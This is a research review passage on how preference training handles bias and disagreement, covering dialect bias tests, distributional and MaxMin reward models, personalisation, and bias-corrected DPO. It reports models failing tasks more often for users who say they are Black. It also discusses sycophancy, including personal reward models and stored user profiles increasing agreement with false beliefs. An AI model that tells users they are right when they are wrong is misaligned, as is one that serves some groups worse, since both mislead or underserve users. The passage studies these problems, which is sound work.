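In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested how two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, treat users. They asked each model to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

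Gemma failed to complete the task an estimated 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. The researchers call the much lower rates in dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety behaviour.

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and most of the rest were replies such as a request for the full prompt. These softer failures made up about 29% of replies to the user who said he was Black, 5% of replies to African American English, and 4% of replies to standard English with no stated identity. The large difference was therefore between prompts with and without a personal introduction. African American English did no better than standard English, though Singapore English did, at under 1%. The extra failures for a user who says he is Black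 are still a problem, because the three men's introductions differed only in the word for their group.

The dialect prompts also produced slightly more negative text. The gap in negativity between the response and the original Wikipedia text was 0.006 larger with the African American English prompt than with the standard English one, and 0.016 larger with the Singapore English prompt, on a measure based on probabilities from 0 to 1. The researchers used only one instruction per dialect, which they wrote with help from a language model. The instruction in African American English began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which may have come across as a joke. Qwen never failed to complete a task by the researchers' measure, so the results on refusals come from a single model.

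### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested whether this affects bias, using 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Their task resembled the implicit prompts in *Aligned but Blind*. For example, a model had to label words about careers and families with "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every label fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall lean and −1 means every label goes against the stereotype.

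| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning was associated with a drop of about 69% for the GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference to the other two. The GPT comparison is between two separate models, so something other than reasoning may have contributed. The Claude comparison is cleaner because the researchers turned reasoning on and off in one model. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so they asked it to think step by step.

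To find out whether reasoning weakens word associations in general, Apsel and Jones tested words such as "cause" and "restore". People rate these as neutral, but "cause" often appears near words for bad things and "restore" near words for good things. Reasoning did not reduce those associations in any model. They suggest that reasoning brings in values from training that apply to social groups but not to ordinary words.

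Their results for individual stereotypes fit the idea that a model first has to recognise the subject. Reasoning reduced bias most for race and guilt, and least for skin tone, where the words were "dark" and "light". Those words, like "black" in Sun and colleagues' test, often have nothing to do with people. The reduction could also come from the model recognising a well-known kind of test, in which case it might not carry over to hiring or other decisions.

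### Choices made on someone's behalf

By late 2026, people were using AI agents to book travel, shop and send messages, so stereotypes could affect many small choices. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to play people of different races, gender identities and political views in everyday situations. The 20 characters in each group all faced the same choice between two reasonable actions. The researchers call the resulting bias implicit because the model never states a stereotype, although each character's description specifies the group.

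The groups chose significantly differently in 506 cases. Across 20 situations that offered a formal and an informal option, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that assumed a real user from one of the first two groups preferred the informal option might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, and leave the user without a record if something went wrong.

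The researchers found the 506 cases by looking for bias, so the count doesn't show how common such bias is. They tested 804 combinations of an activity and a social characteristic, and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if the groups didn't differ. Even if the groups never differed, up to about 150 combinations could have passed a 5% significance test within four attempts, so chance can't account for most of the cases. The researchers also repeated 306 of the cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices fell in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, respectively. Models from three developers evidently share many of these patterns, but the results don't show whether the models learned them from similar web text or from similar feedback.

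The same study gives some evidence of how people might judge such behaviour. The researchers asked 500 US adults which of two cases more urgently needed a review for bias. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another wrote that "it definitely fits". Of the 88 participants whose explanations the researchers analysed, eight used a stereotype to defend a difference, and seven rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype.

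If annotators did the same when comparing responses, their feedback would penalise unfamiliar stereotypes but not familiar ones, and averaging would not cancel this error. However, the participants were choosing cases for review, not training a model, and only a small minority openly relied on stereotypes.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

Comparing a base model with an aligned one can't isolate the effect of human preferences, because developers usually fine-tune on example answers first, then on human preferences between answers, and add safety data along the way. Any of these could teach a model to reject an explicit stereotype. GPT-3.5 and the aligned Llama 3 had both been through several kinds of training, so neither comparison shows that annotators' choices caused a change, let alone that averaging those choices did.

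Much of the prejudice probably comes from pretraining. Hofmann and colleagues found covert stereotypes in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, none of which had received human feedback. They point out that web text includes mockery of African American English. They also suggest that overt racism is less common in finished models because developers know about it, filter it out and train against it, whereas they had no comparable measures against covert racism. Haq and Saldías cite research finding that African American English appears in at most 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because automatic quality filters remove it.

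Reward models start from pretrained networks, so they can also inherit prejudice from them. In the test of ten reward models, those built on the same base model ranked words more similarly than their benchmark results alone would predict. The later experiment with Llama and Gemma used identical comparisons and showed that values can carry over from the base model. In that experiment, Christian and colleagues also derived reward scores directly from the base models' word probabilities and found the same differences between Llama and Gemma. But they studied values such as achievement and relationships, not prejudice against social groups. Mire and colleagues' 17 reward models differed in both base model and training data, so their results can't show which of the two a prejudice came from.

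*Aligning to What?* (2025) is the closest test of preference training itself. It applied DPO to two base models, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, using three preference datasets, including the Helpful and Harmless data, and compared one pass through that data with three. The two base models began with very different covert biases, which largely survived training. The study also trained on comparisons translated into African American English. Training only on the translations shifted the model's associations slightly more than training on a mixture of both dialects, but neither removed the original pattern.

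This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, because the researchers controlled the training. It suggests ordinary preference data has little effect on covert dialect bias. But the researchers pooled the comparisons in the usual way for every version, so we can't tell from this experiment what pooling contributed.

None of these studies isolates the effect of pooling annotators' judgments. To do so, researchers would have to train models from the same base on the same human comparisons, varying only how they combine the judgments, and measure overt and covert bias. Ali and colleagues did most of this in the toxicity experiment described earlier, but they didn't test whether the models judged people by dialect.

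### What an unchanged bias means for amplification

If preference training leaves covert bias unchanged, it has not amplified that bias relative to the base policy. This happens when the reward doesn't depend on the trait. For example, if the base policy suggests a low-status job to 60% of people who write in African American English, the trained policy would still suggest one to 60% of them.

Several things could keep the reward from depending on the trait. The comparisons may contain no prompts in the dialect, or never offer a choice between a low-status job and a better one. Some annotators may prefer the stereotyped suggestion while an equal number prefer the alternative, so their preferences cancel out. Or annotators may see only one suggestion at a time, so they can't tell that writers of standard English get better ones. An unchanged bias is therefore not evidence that the annotators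 were free of prejudice.

A model can still be more biased than its annotators even if preference training leaves its bias unchanged. Suppose the model chooses the low-status job 60% of the time both before and after preference training, but only 52% of the annotators would have chosen it. The excess would come from pretraining, and averaging the annotators' feedback differently would not remove it unless their comparisons covered the behaviour.

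*Aligned but Blind* reports a rise in bias, which could be amplification relative to the base policy. Pooled feedback would explain the rise only if responses that linked "black" with negative words tended to score higher. Preference datasets probably contain few prompts that ask the model to pair "black" and "white" with words from a list, so few annotators would have judged such an answer directly. The rise is more likely a side effect of what the model learned from other prompts, including how to follow instructions and when to treat a subject as sensitive.

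## Can training represent disagreement instead of averaging it?

Developers can represent disagreement by changing what the reward model predicts. It can predict a range of scores for each response, which requires no information about the annotators. It can score responses separately for each group, but developers then need to know which choices came from the same person. It can also learn one user's preferences, which requires many choices from that user. With any of these methods, developers still have to decide which answer the chatbot gives when people want different ones.

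### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count theorem, also proposed an alternative called distributional preference learning (DPL). Their reward model gives each response a probability distribution over scores. In the mean-and-variance version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the score as normally distributed. In the categorical version, it outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's. In the mean-and-variance version, this is

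P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, A wins 92% of comparisons when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A close vote can therefore mean either that the responses are about equally good or that people disagree strongly about them. The spread is meant to represent hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it can remain however many comparisons the developer collects.

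To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, the researchers calculate the share of variation in scores that the prompt and response explain:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response).

They tried this on each part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and on both parts together.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
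|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture of criteria without labels identifying which criterion applied. But 0.53 is the result for mixed data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so the number alone doesn't show whether the data are mixed. A developer with only the mixed dataset would have nothing to compare it with.

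Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to choose between responses. They compared each response's 1st percentile, a score it would almost always exceed, instead of its mean. This penalises responses that some annotators would score very low. They tested the rule on the jailbreak prompts described earlier.

| Reward model trained on both criteria | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
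|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores helped only when combined with the cautious rule. When the researchers compared replies by their mean scores, both versions preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. They tested the rule only on reward models, not on a chatbot trained with them.

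The same caution would do harm in the college example, where 20% of annotators rank the Pell Grant response first and 80% rank it last. To reproduce those votes exactly, the categorical version must score the grant below both alternatives 80% of the time and above both 20% of the time. The grant then has the lowest 1st percentile, so the rule would steer the chatbot away from the response that low-income students need. Yet by the example's utilities, essay advice is the riskier choice, because it is worth only 0.10 to low-income students, while the grant is worth at least 0.50 to everyone. DPL can't detect this difference because the comparisons show only which response each person preferred.

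### Spotting the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models on the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. DPL's training uses only which response won, but they also used ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. In their mean-and-variance model, a gap of less than 0.5 between two scores counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the share of annotators who chose it. For HelpSteer2, they also built a model that predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5.

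The table shows how often each model picked the response an annotator preferred, and how well it detected divisive pairs, meaning those on which annotators had strong opposing preferences. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random other pair, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
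|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all judgments | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| DPL, mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang, mean-and-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Zhang, scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best detection score on HelpSteer2 is 0.16 above the Bradley–Terry model's, with little loss of accuracy, but it is still modest. Suppose 15% of pairs are divisive, as in HelpSteer2, and the model's measure of divisiveness is normally distributed with the same spread for divisive and other pairs. If a developer flagged the 15% of pairs that looked most divisive, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would actually be divisive.

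That may be enough to help people search for problems. Zhang and colleagues used their model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, by divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in eight the prompt was ambiguous. They argue that such a model costs less than collecting several judgments of every pair, although training it requires some pairs with several judgments. They suggest removing divisive pairs or treating them differently during RLHF, but they did not train a chatbot that way.

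### What the spread can mean

Comparisons don't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of the predicted choices. This doesn't affect r², because its numerator and denominator scale by the same factor. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ between prompts without changing the fit. A wider spread on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree more about it.

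Their remedy is to add two coarse labels to each response, which record whether it clears a low threshold τ₁ and a higher one τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the chances of clearing each threshold. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that clears the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If it cleared the lower one only 69% of the time, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 2. Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better results from PPO and best-of-N on four datasets where preferences diverge. But their labels came from other reward models and AI judges. An ordinary reward model gives a response one score, so its labels can't directly show that people disagree about it.

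A normal distribution also has only one peak. If half of all annotators would score a response 1 and half would score it 5, the curve peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) avoids this with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Its model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution that can have any number of peaks. In a comparison with repeated human judgments, the distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. But for ordinary RLHF, the researchers propose averaging these scores, which removes the disagreement before it reaches the chatbot.

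Better curves also can't show why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two populations produce the same vote shares, no number of anonymous comparisons can tell them apart, even across many prompts. To find out whether the same people keep dissenting, developers need to link choices to annotators. DPL doesn't need this link, but variational preference learning, which learns a reward function for each user, needs annotator IDs during training, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026).

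### Three objectives and one short story

Suppose a developer knows that 80% of users who share a short story want praise and 20% want to hear its faults. A third possible response gives some of each. These utilities are invented:

| Response | Utility to the 80% | Utility to the 20% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Faults | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
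| Some of each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Maximising average utility gives everyone praise. Maximising the utility of the worst-off group gives everyone a mix of praise and faults. A personal objective gives praise to the 80% and faults to the 20%, so everyone gets a utility of 1.0. If everyone must get the same response, protecting the worst-off group raises utility by 0.5 for the minority but lowers it by 0.4 for each member of the much larger majority.

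Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give a formula that covers the range between the average and the worst-off person:

combined score = (1/α) × ln(average of exp(α × r)).

This becomes the ordinary average as α approaches zero, and it approaches the lowest score as α becomes very negative. In the short story example, the choice changes from praise to some of each when α falls to about −2.5. The developer can't determine the right α by comparing responses, because α expresses how much one person's loss should count against another's gain.

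*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work on when the best single policy is the one that maximises average reward across types of people. Even finding that policy may require developers to know who each annotator is, or at least their type, and they often lack this information.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that groups annotators by their choices. Developers set the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They assign each annotator to the reward model under which that person's choices are most probable, then retrain each model on its annotators' choices. They repeat these two steps until the assignments settle. During reinforcement learning, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest average reward and train the chatbot to score higher on that group's reward model,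 with the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot.

The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Simulated annotators who wanted positive reviews supplied 80% of the preferences, and others who wanted short reviews supplied 20%. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because a review can be both, the test didn't show what happens when the two groups' preferences conflict.

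A larger test used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from pairs of groups with different tastes. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller one. This is direct evidence that pooling feedback can lead a reward model to predict a minority's choices poorly, though the annotators were artificial.

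The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table shows win rates averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin-RLHF served the second group about 12 points better than a reward model trained mostly on the first group's choices, without serving the first group any worse. But the paper describes clustering only for equally large groups, so the top row is the fairer comparison. The gain there is about four points, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. The clustering placed every simulated annotator correctly after four rounds, but real people may not fall into two distinct groups. The method also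 sorts people only by their choices, so annotators who share a careless habit, such as always picking the longer answer, could form their own group. If that group had the lowest reward, training would focus on raising its reward.

Scores are also hard to compare between groups because each group's zero point is arbitrary. In the short story example, adding 1 to every score for the 20% would make praise worth 1.0 to the majority and 1.1 to the minority. The worst-off rule would then choose praise, although nobody's preferences had changed. Developers have to choose a convention for setting each group's zero point, and the preference comparisons don't determine which convention is fair.

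The worst-off rule also rewards exaggeration. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators report how often a model should give each of two answers. One annotator wants 60% and 40%, and everyone else wants 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest share anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%, giving 33% and 67%. If the first annotator instead reports 87% and 13%, the result is 60% and 40%, which is what that person wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect their reports have on others, perhaps through their pay.

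Training to maximize the lowest group's score may not be the best way to raise that score. In *APPA*, this method made the groups' scores more equal, but the worst-served group still scored lower than when training adapted each group's weight.

### When the worst-off group is small

The smallest groups may need MaxMin-RLHF most, but it has the least data from them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it roughly as well as the majority. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, a reward model trained on those 100 has ten times the error of one trained on the whole dataset.

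Their solution, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups care about many of the same qualities but weigh them differently. The reward model learns shared features from everyone's choices, then combines them using separate weights for each group. The chatbot still trains on the worst-off group's reward. Unlike Chakraborty and colleagues, the researchers assumed they already knew which group each annotator belonged to.

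The tests used film reviews and school mathematics problems. In mathematics, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions, while the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
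|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped small minorities in both tests, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. This may be because the shared features suit a minority less well when it cares about something the majority ignores. In the review test, both groups valued brevity to some extent, which favoured sharing. Some of the differences may also come from chance variation between training runs, since MaxMin-RLHF did worse on mathematics with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and more data from the minority should not make it worse.

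Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on the error for every group, and the bound shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That seems optimistic for very small groups. Other people's choices can help the model learn to recognize a trait such as brevity, but only the group's own choices can show how much it values that trait. Park and colleagues' bound for a similar model of individuals has one term that shrinks as everyone's data grows and another that shrinks only as the individual's own data grows.

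### A reward model for each person

Park and colleagues train a reward model's shared features on everyone's comparisons and learn a separate set of weights for each person. A new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to learn their weights. If there are too few comparisons for that, the developer can group people into clusters and train one reward model per cluster. More clusters fit people's tastes more closely but leave less data for each, so the best number depends on how much people differ and how many comparisons they have made.

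The researchers tested this on judgments of Reddit post summaries from the five most active annotators, with 5,373 training comparisons each. They built reward models on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. With Llama, both the personal models and a version with two clusters predicted the annotators' choices significantly better than one pooled model. The method worked less well when the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only a final layer, so people's differences weren't just different weights on features the model already had.

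This evidence comes from real people, but only five of them, and few users would make 5,000 comparisons. Annotators in the five-country Community Alignment dataset made about 65 each. *TIGER* (2026) trains reward models on individual researchers' taste in research ideas, using ratings from two PhD researchers who each rated 2,000 ideas. It also compares each person's reward model with models trained on other people's ratings. This check is important because a model could predict someone's ratings well just by learning what nearly everyone likes.

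Smaller amounts of data may not be enough. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and strong AI judges did about as well. The trained annotators who gave the ratings agreed only moderately with each other. The paper suggests that the user should ideally be the judge, since anyone else has to guess what the user would want.

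Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the broader case that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Someone whose tastes differ from the majority's on formality, length and detail gets responses that suit them poorly on all three. Personalisation would help such people without making the majority worse off, as in the short story example. To answer the objection about cost, Gârbacea points to small add-on modules that store each user's preferences. Thousands of these can run on one graphics processor. A model can also use preferences included in its prompt, with no extra training.

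Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea replies that some, such as preferences about communication style, are fairly stable, while others should change with the situation. That is plausible, but a personal reward model learns from only one person, so other people's choices can't cancel out that person's errors. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that some feedback reflects no preference at all, the model could learn a user's passing whims as if they were lasting.

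### When people prefer to hear that they are right

Training on one user's feedback can also strengthen a consistent mistake. Suppose annotators overall choose the response that agrees with a user's false belief 55% of the time, but one user chooses it 80% of the time. If the base policy agrees half the time, training at β = 5 raises agreement to 73% with the pooled score and to 99.9% with that user's own score.

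Studies of chatbots with memory give some reason to worry about personal reward models, although they don't test them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that several models agreed with users more when they had a stored profile of the user. GPT 5.1 showed no such increase, and according to the paper, it is unclear how much each part of personalisation contributes. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for excessive personalisation, tests whether a chatbot with a user's profile accepts false statements related to that profile.

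Gârbacea proposes limiting what developers personalise. Style, tone, length and technical level could vary freely, but facts, safety-critical information and protections for other people would stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics would need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them. Under these limits, developers couldn't train a model on a user's preference for being agreed with about facts. But a comparison doesn't record whether the user chose a response for its tone or its claims, so developers would need another way to separate the two.

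Gârbacea also argues that pooling feedback poses a risk to public debate, citing research in which prolonged use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. That finding is a reason to worry about everyone using similar models, but it doesn't show that pooled feedback made the models similar.

### Choosing a default

Even a personalised chatbot needs a starting point for new users, because they have no history. If it starts from the average user, it takes longer to adapt to people with minority preferences. Suppose 80% of users prefer praise, 20% prefer criticism, and everyone follows their own preference 80% of the time. After a new user picks praise once, the chance that they belong to the majority is 94%. A new user has to pick criticism three times in a row before the chance that they belong to the minority reaches 94%.

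Some answers also have to suit many people at once, such as a public information page or a reply that one user forwards to others. Chua and colleagues warn that methods designed to respect diversity can still produce a single answer if they reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Preference matching would instead vary the answer in proportion to people's preferences, but a person who asks once gets only one answer, which may not be the one they wanted.

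A chatbot could instead respond to disagreement openly, by asking what the user wants or by answering each reasonable reading of the question. Current evaluation methods may discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to ambiguous prompts out of 10. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while requests for clarification averaged 6.94. Training a chatbot on such a judge's scores would teach it to ask less often.

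## Can a known bias be removed from the labels or the reward?

Separate reward models for different groups of people don't help when nearly everyone shares a bias. If most annotators in every group favour longer answers, every group's reward model will score them higher. A developer who can identify the bias can estimate how much it affects annotators' choices and keep that effect out of training, subtract a penalty from the reward, or give less weight to the annotators who seem to cause it. They can also replace annotators with an AI judge that follows written rules, but the judge may have biases of its own.

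### A bias term in the choice model

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add the bias to the Bradley–Terry model. The developer first declares an attribute, such as being much longer than the other response. Let g be 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it, and let θ measure how strongly annotators favour it. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) + θ × g(A) − r(B) − θ × g(B)).

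If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, θ cancels and training works as in ordinary DPO. If only one has it, θ can explain part of the choice. Training then changes the model less than DPO would when the chosen response is the one the bias favours, and more when it is the other one.

The simplest bias-adjusted (BA) version estimates one θ for all annotators and doesn't need to know who made each choice. Another version estimates a θ for each annotator, made up of a shared average and a personal deviation. Both produce almost the same trained model, because the model isn't told who the annotator is and so can't express the deviations. But the deviations do describe the annotators. In a test with artificial annotators, the estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98.

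Comparisons alone can't show how much of a shared preference is bias. In the 60/40 vote on the short story, the reward gap and θ must add up to 0.405. The data fit equally well if praise is better by 0.405 and nobody is biased, or if praise is no better and annotators are biased toward it by 0.405. Suppose one annotator picks praise 80% of the time and another 50%. Their choices show that the first favours praise by 1.39 more than the second, but not which of them is unbiased. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity exists for any reward function and call the choice of how to resolve it normative.

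Both θ and the model can learn the shared preference, and by default the one that learns faster absorbs most of it. θ starts at zero and the model starts at its base policy. Because θ learns faster, the model keeps roughly the attribute rate it began with. The result therefore depends on training settings. When each annotator had a separate θ with no shared average, the average bias grew too slowly, and the method removed only 17% of the length that DPO had added, compared with about half for the other versions. In a different test, the method removed 93% of a planted bias, but only 72% at four times the model's original learning rate.

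### Names, length and formatting

To test biases of a known size, the researchers signed existing chatbot responses with first names from published lists of names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. They simulated 60 annotators who chose according to quality scores plus a planted bias. On average, these annotators favoured women's names and Black-coded names, although a third of them favoured white-coded names. For length and formatting, the researchers used the real judgments of MultiPref's 227 annotators and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response.

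The table shows results for a small Qwen model. The name columns give the probability the model assigned to each kind of name when signing an answer. The length gap is how much better the trained model predicted annotators' choices when one response was long than when both were similar in length. A positive gap suggests that the model has learned the annotators' preference for long responses.

| Training | Women's names | Black-coded names | Average length (tokens) | Length gap (points) |
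|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.8% | 51.7% | 289 | – |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 385 | 12.6 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 54.9% | 60.8% | 341 | 1.9 |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 54.2% | 59.5% | 335 | 0.1 |
| R-DPO, which penalises length | – | – | 311 | −4.0 |
| SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens | – | – | 421 | 8.8 |
| Group-DRO, which favours the groups fitted worst | 92.7% | 94.1% | 390 | 12.2 |

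Across this model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift in names. This test favoured the method, because the artificial annotators followed the equation it assumes. With real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the added length in both models, which may be appropriate, since longer answers are sometimes better. Group-DRO barely reduced length, because the annotators all shared that bias rather than disagreeing about it. R-DPO removed more length than BA-DPO, but its negative gap suggests that it taught the model to prefer short answers.

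On MultiPref, the models may already have been biased toward long answers before preference training. The researchers had first fine-tuned each model on the responses that most annotators chose. Long responses won 73% of their comparisons with shorter ones, so this fine-tuning probably lengthened the models' answers. BA-DPO removes only the bias that preference training adds. For names, the researchers avoided this problem by randomly assigning new ones before the fine-tuning.

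Annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO raised its frequency only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between training runs. The small model had still learned the preference. It predicted annotators' choices 6.6 points better when only one response contained Markdown, and BA-DPO reduced that gap to nearly zero.

The method doesn't remove a bias that the developer doesn't declare. When the researchers declared only the gender of the names, the probability of a Black-coded name stayed at 98.6%, and the method removed 28% of the gender bias. The model had learned to sign as a Black woman, so the undeclared preference for Black-coded names also kept women's names common.

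Developers can choose a target for some attributes, such as names, but length has no equally obvious target. The researchers took models that DPO had already biased, swapped the names in the models' answers, and trained the models on the swapped pairs with a fixed correction and no annotators. After adjusting the correction on one model, they brought women's names to 50% and Black-coded names to 47% on average.

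### The smallest penalty that stops a trait from spreading

A developer can also leave the comparisons alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a trait more common. As before, p is the trait's share in the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(β × r) for responses with and without it. Training changes the odds of the trait from p/(1 − p) to

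(p × m₁) / ((1 − p) × m₀).

Subtracting λ from the score of every response with the trait multiplies m₁ by exp(−β × λ). The odds return to their original value when m₁ × exp(−β × λ) = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase the trait and λ is zero.

"Smallest" means that the corrected model stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The divergence comes from changes in the trait's overall share and in the relative probabilities of responses within each group (those with the trait and those without it). The penalty multiplies the probability of every response with the trait by the same factor, so relative probabilities within each group stay the same. It also lowers the trait's share only as far as the limit, p. Any other model that meets the limit is therefore further from the RLHF model.

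In the 60/40 case, praise scores 0.405 and criticism scores 0, so m₁ = exp(0.405 × β) and m₀ = 1. The penalty is ln 1.5, about 0.405, at every β. This exactly cancels the score gap, so the trained model praises as often as the base policy did. The penalty also discards the annotators' judgments about praise. That would be reasonable if praise meant endorsing a false belief, but not if the 60 people simply preferred a kinder tone.

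When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example where a few outstanding corrections scored far above all other responses, the penalty on agreement should be 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2 and zero at β = 3. The average score gap is 0.97 in all three cases, so subtracting it would overcorrect each time.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. With this penalty, agreement with the false belief can rise on some prompts if it falls enough on others. Both versions need a way to recognise false beliefs and agreement with them, and the paper didn't test the correction.

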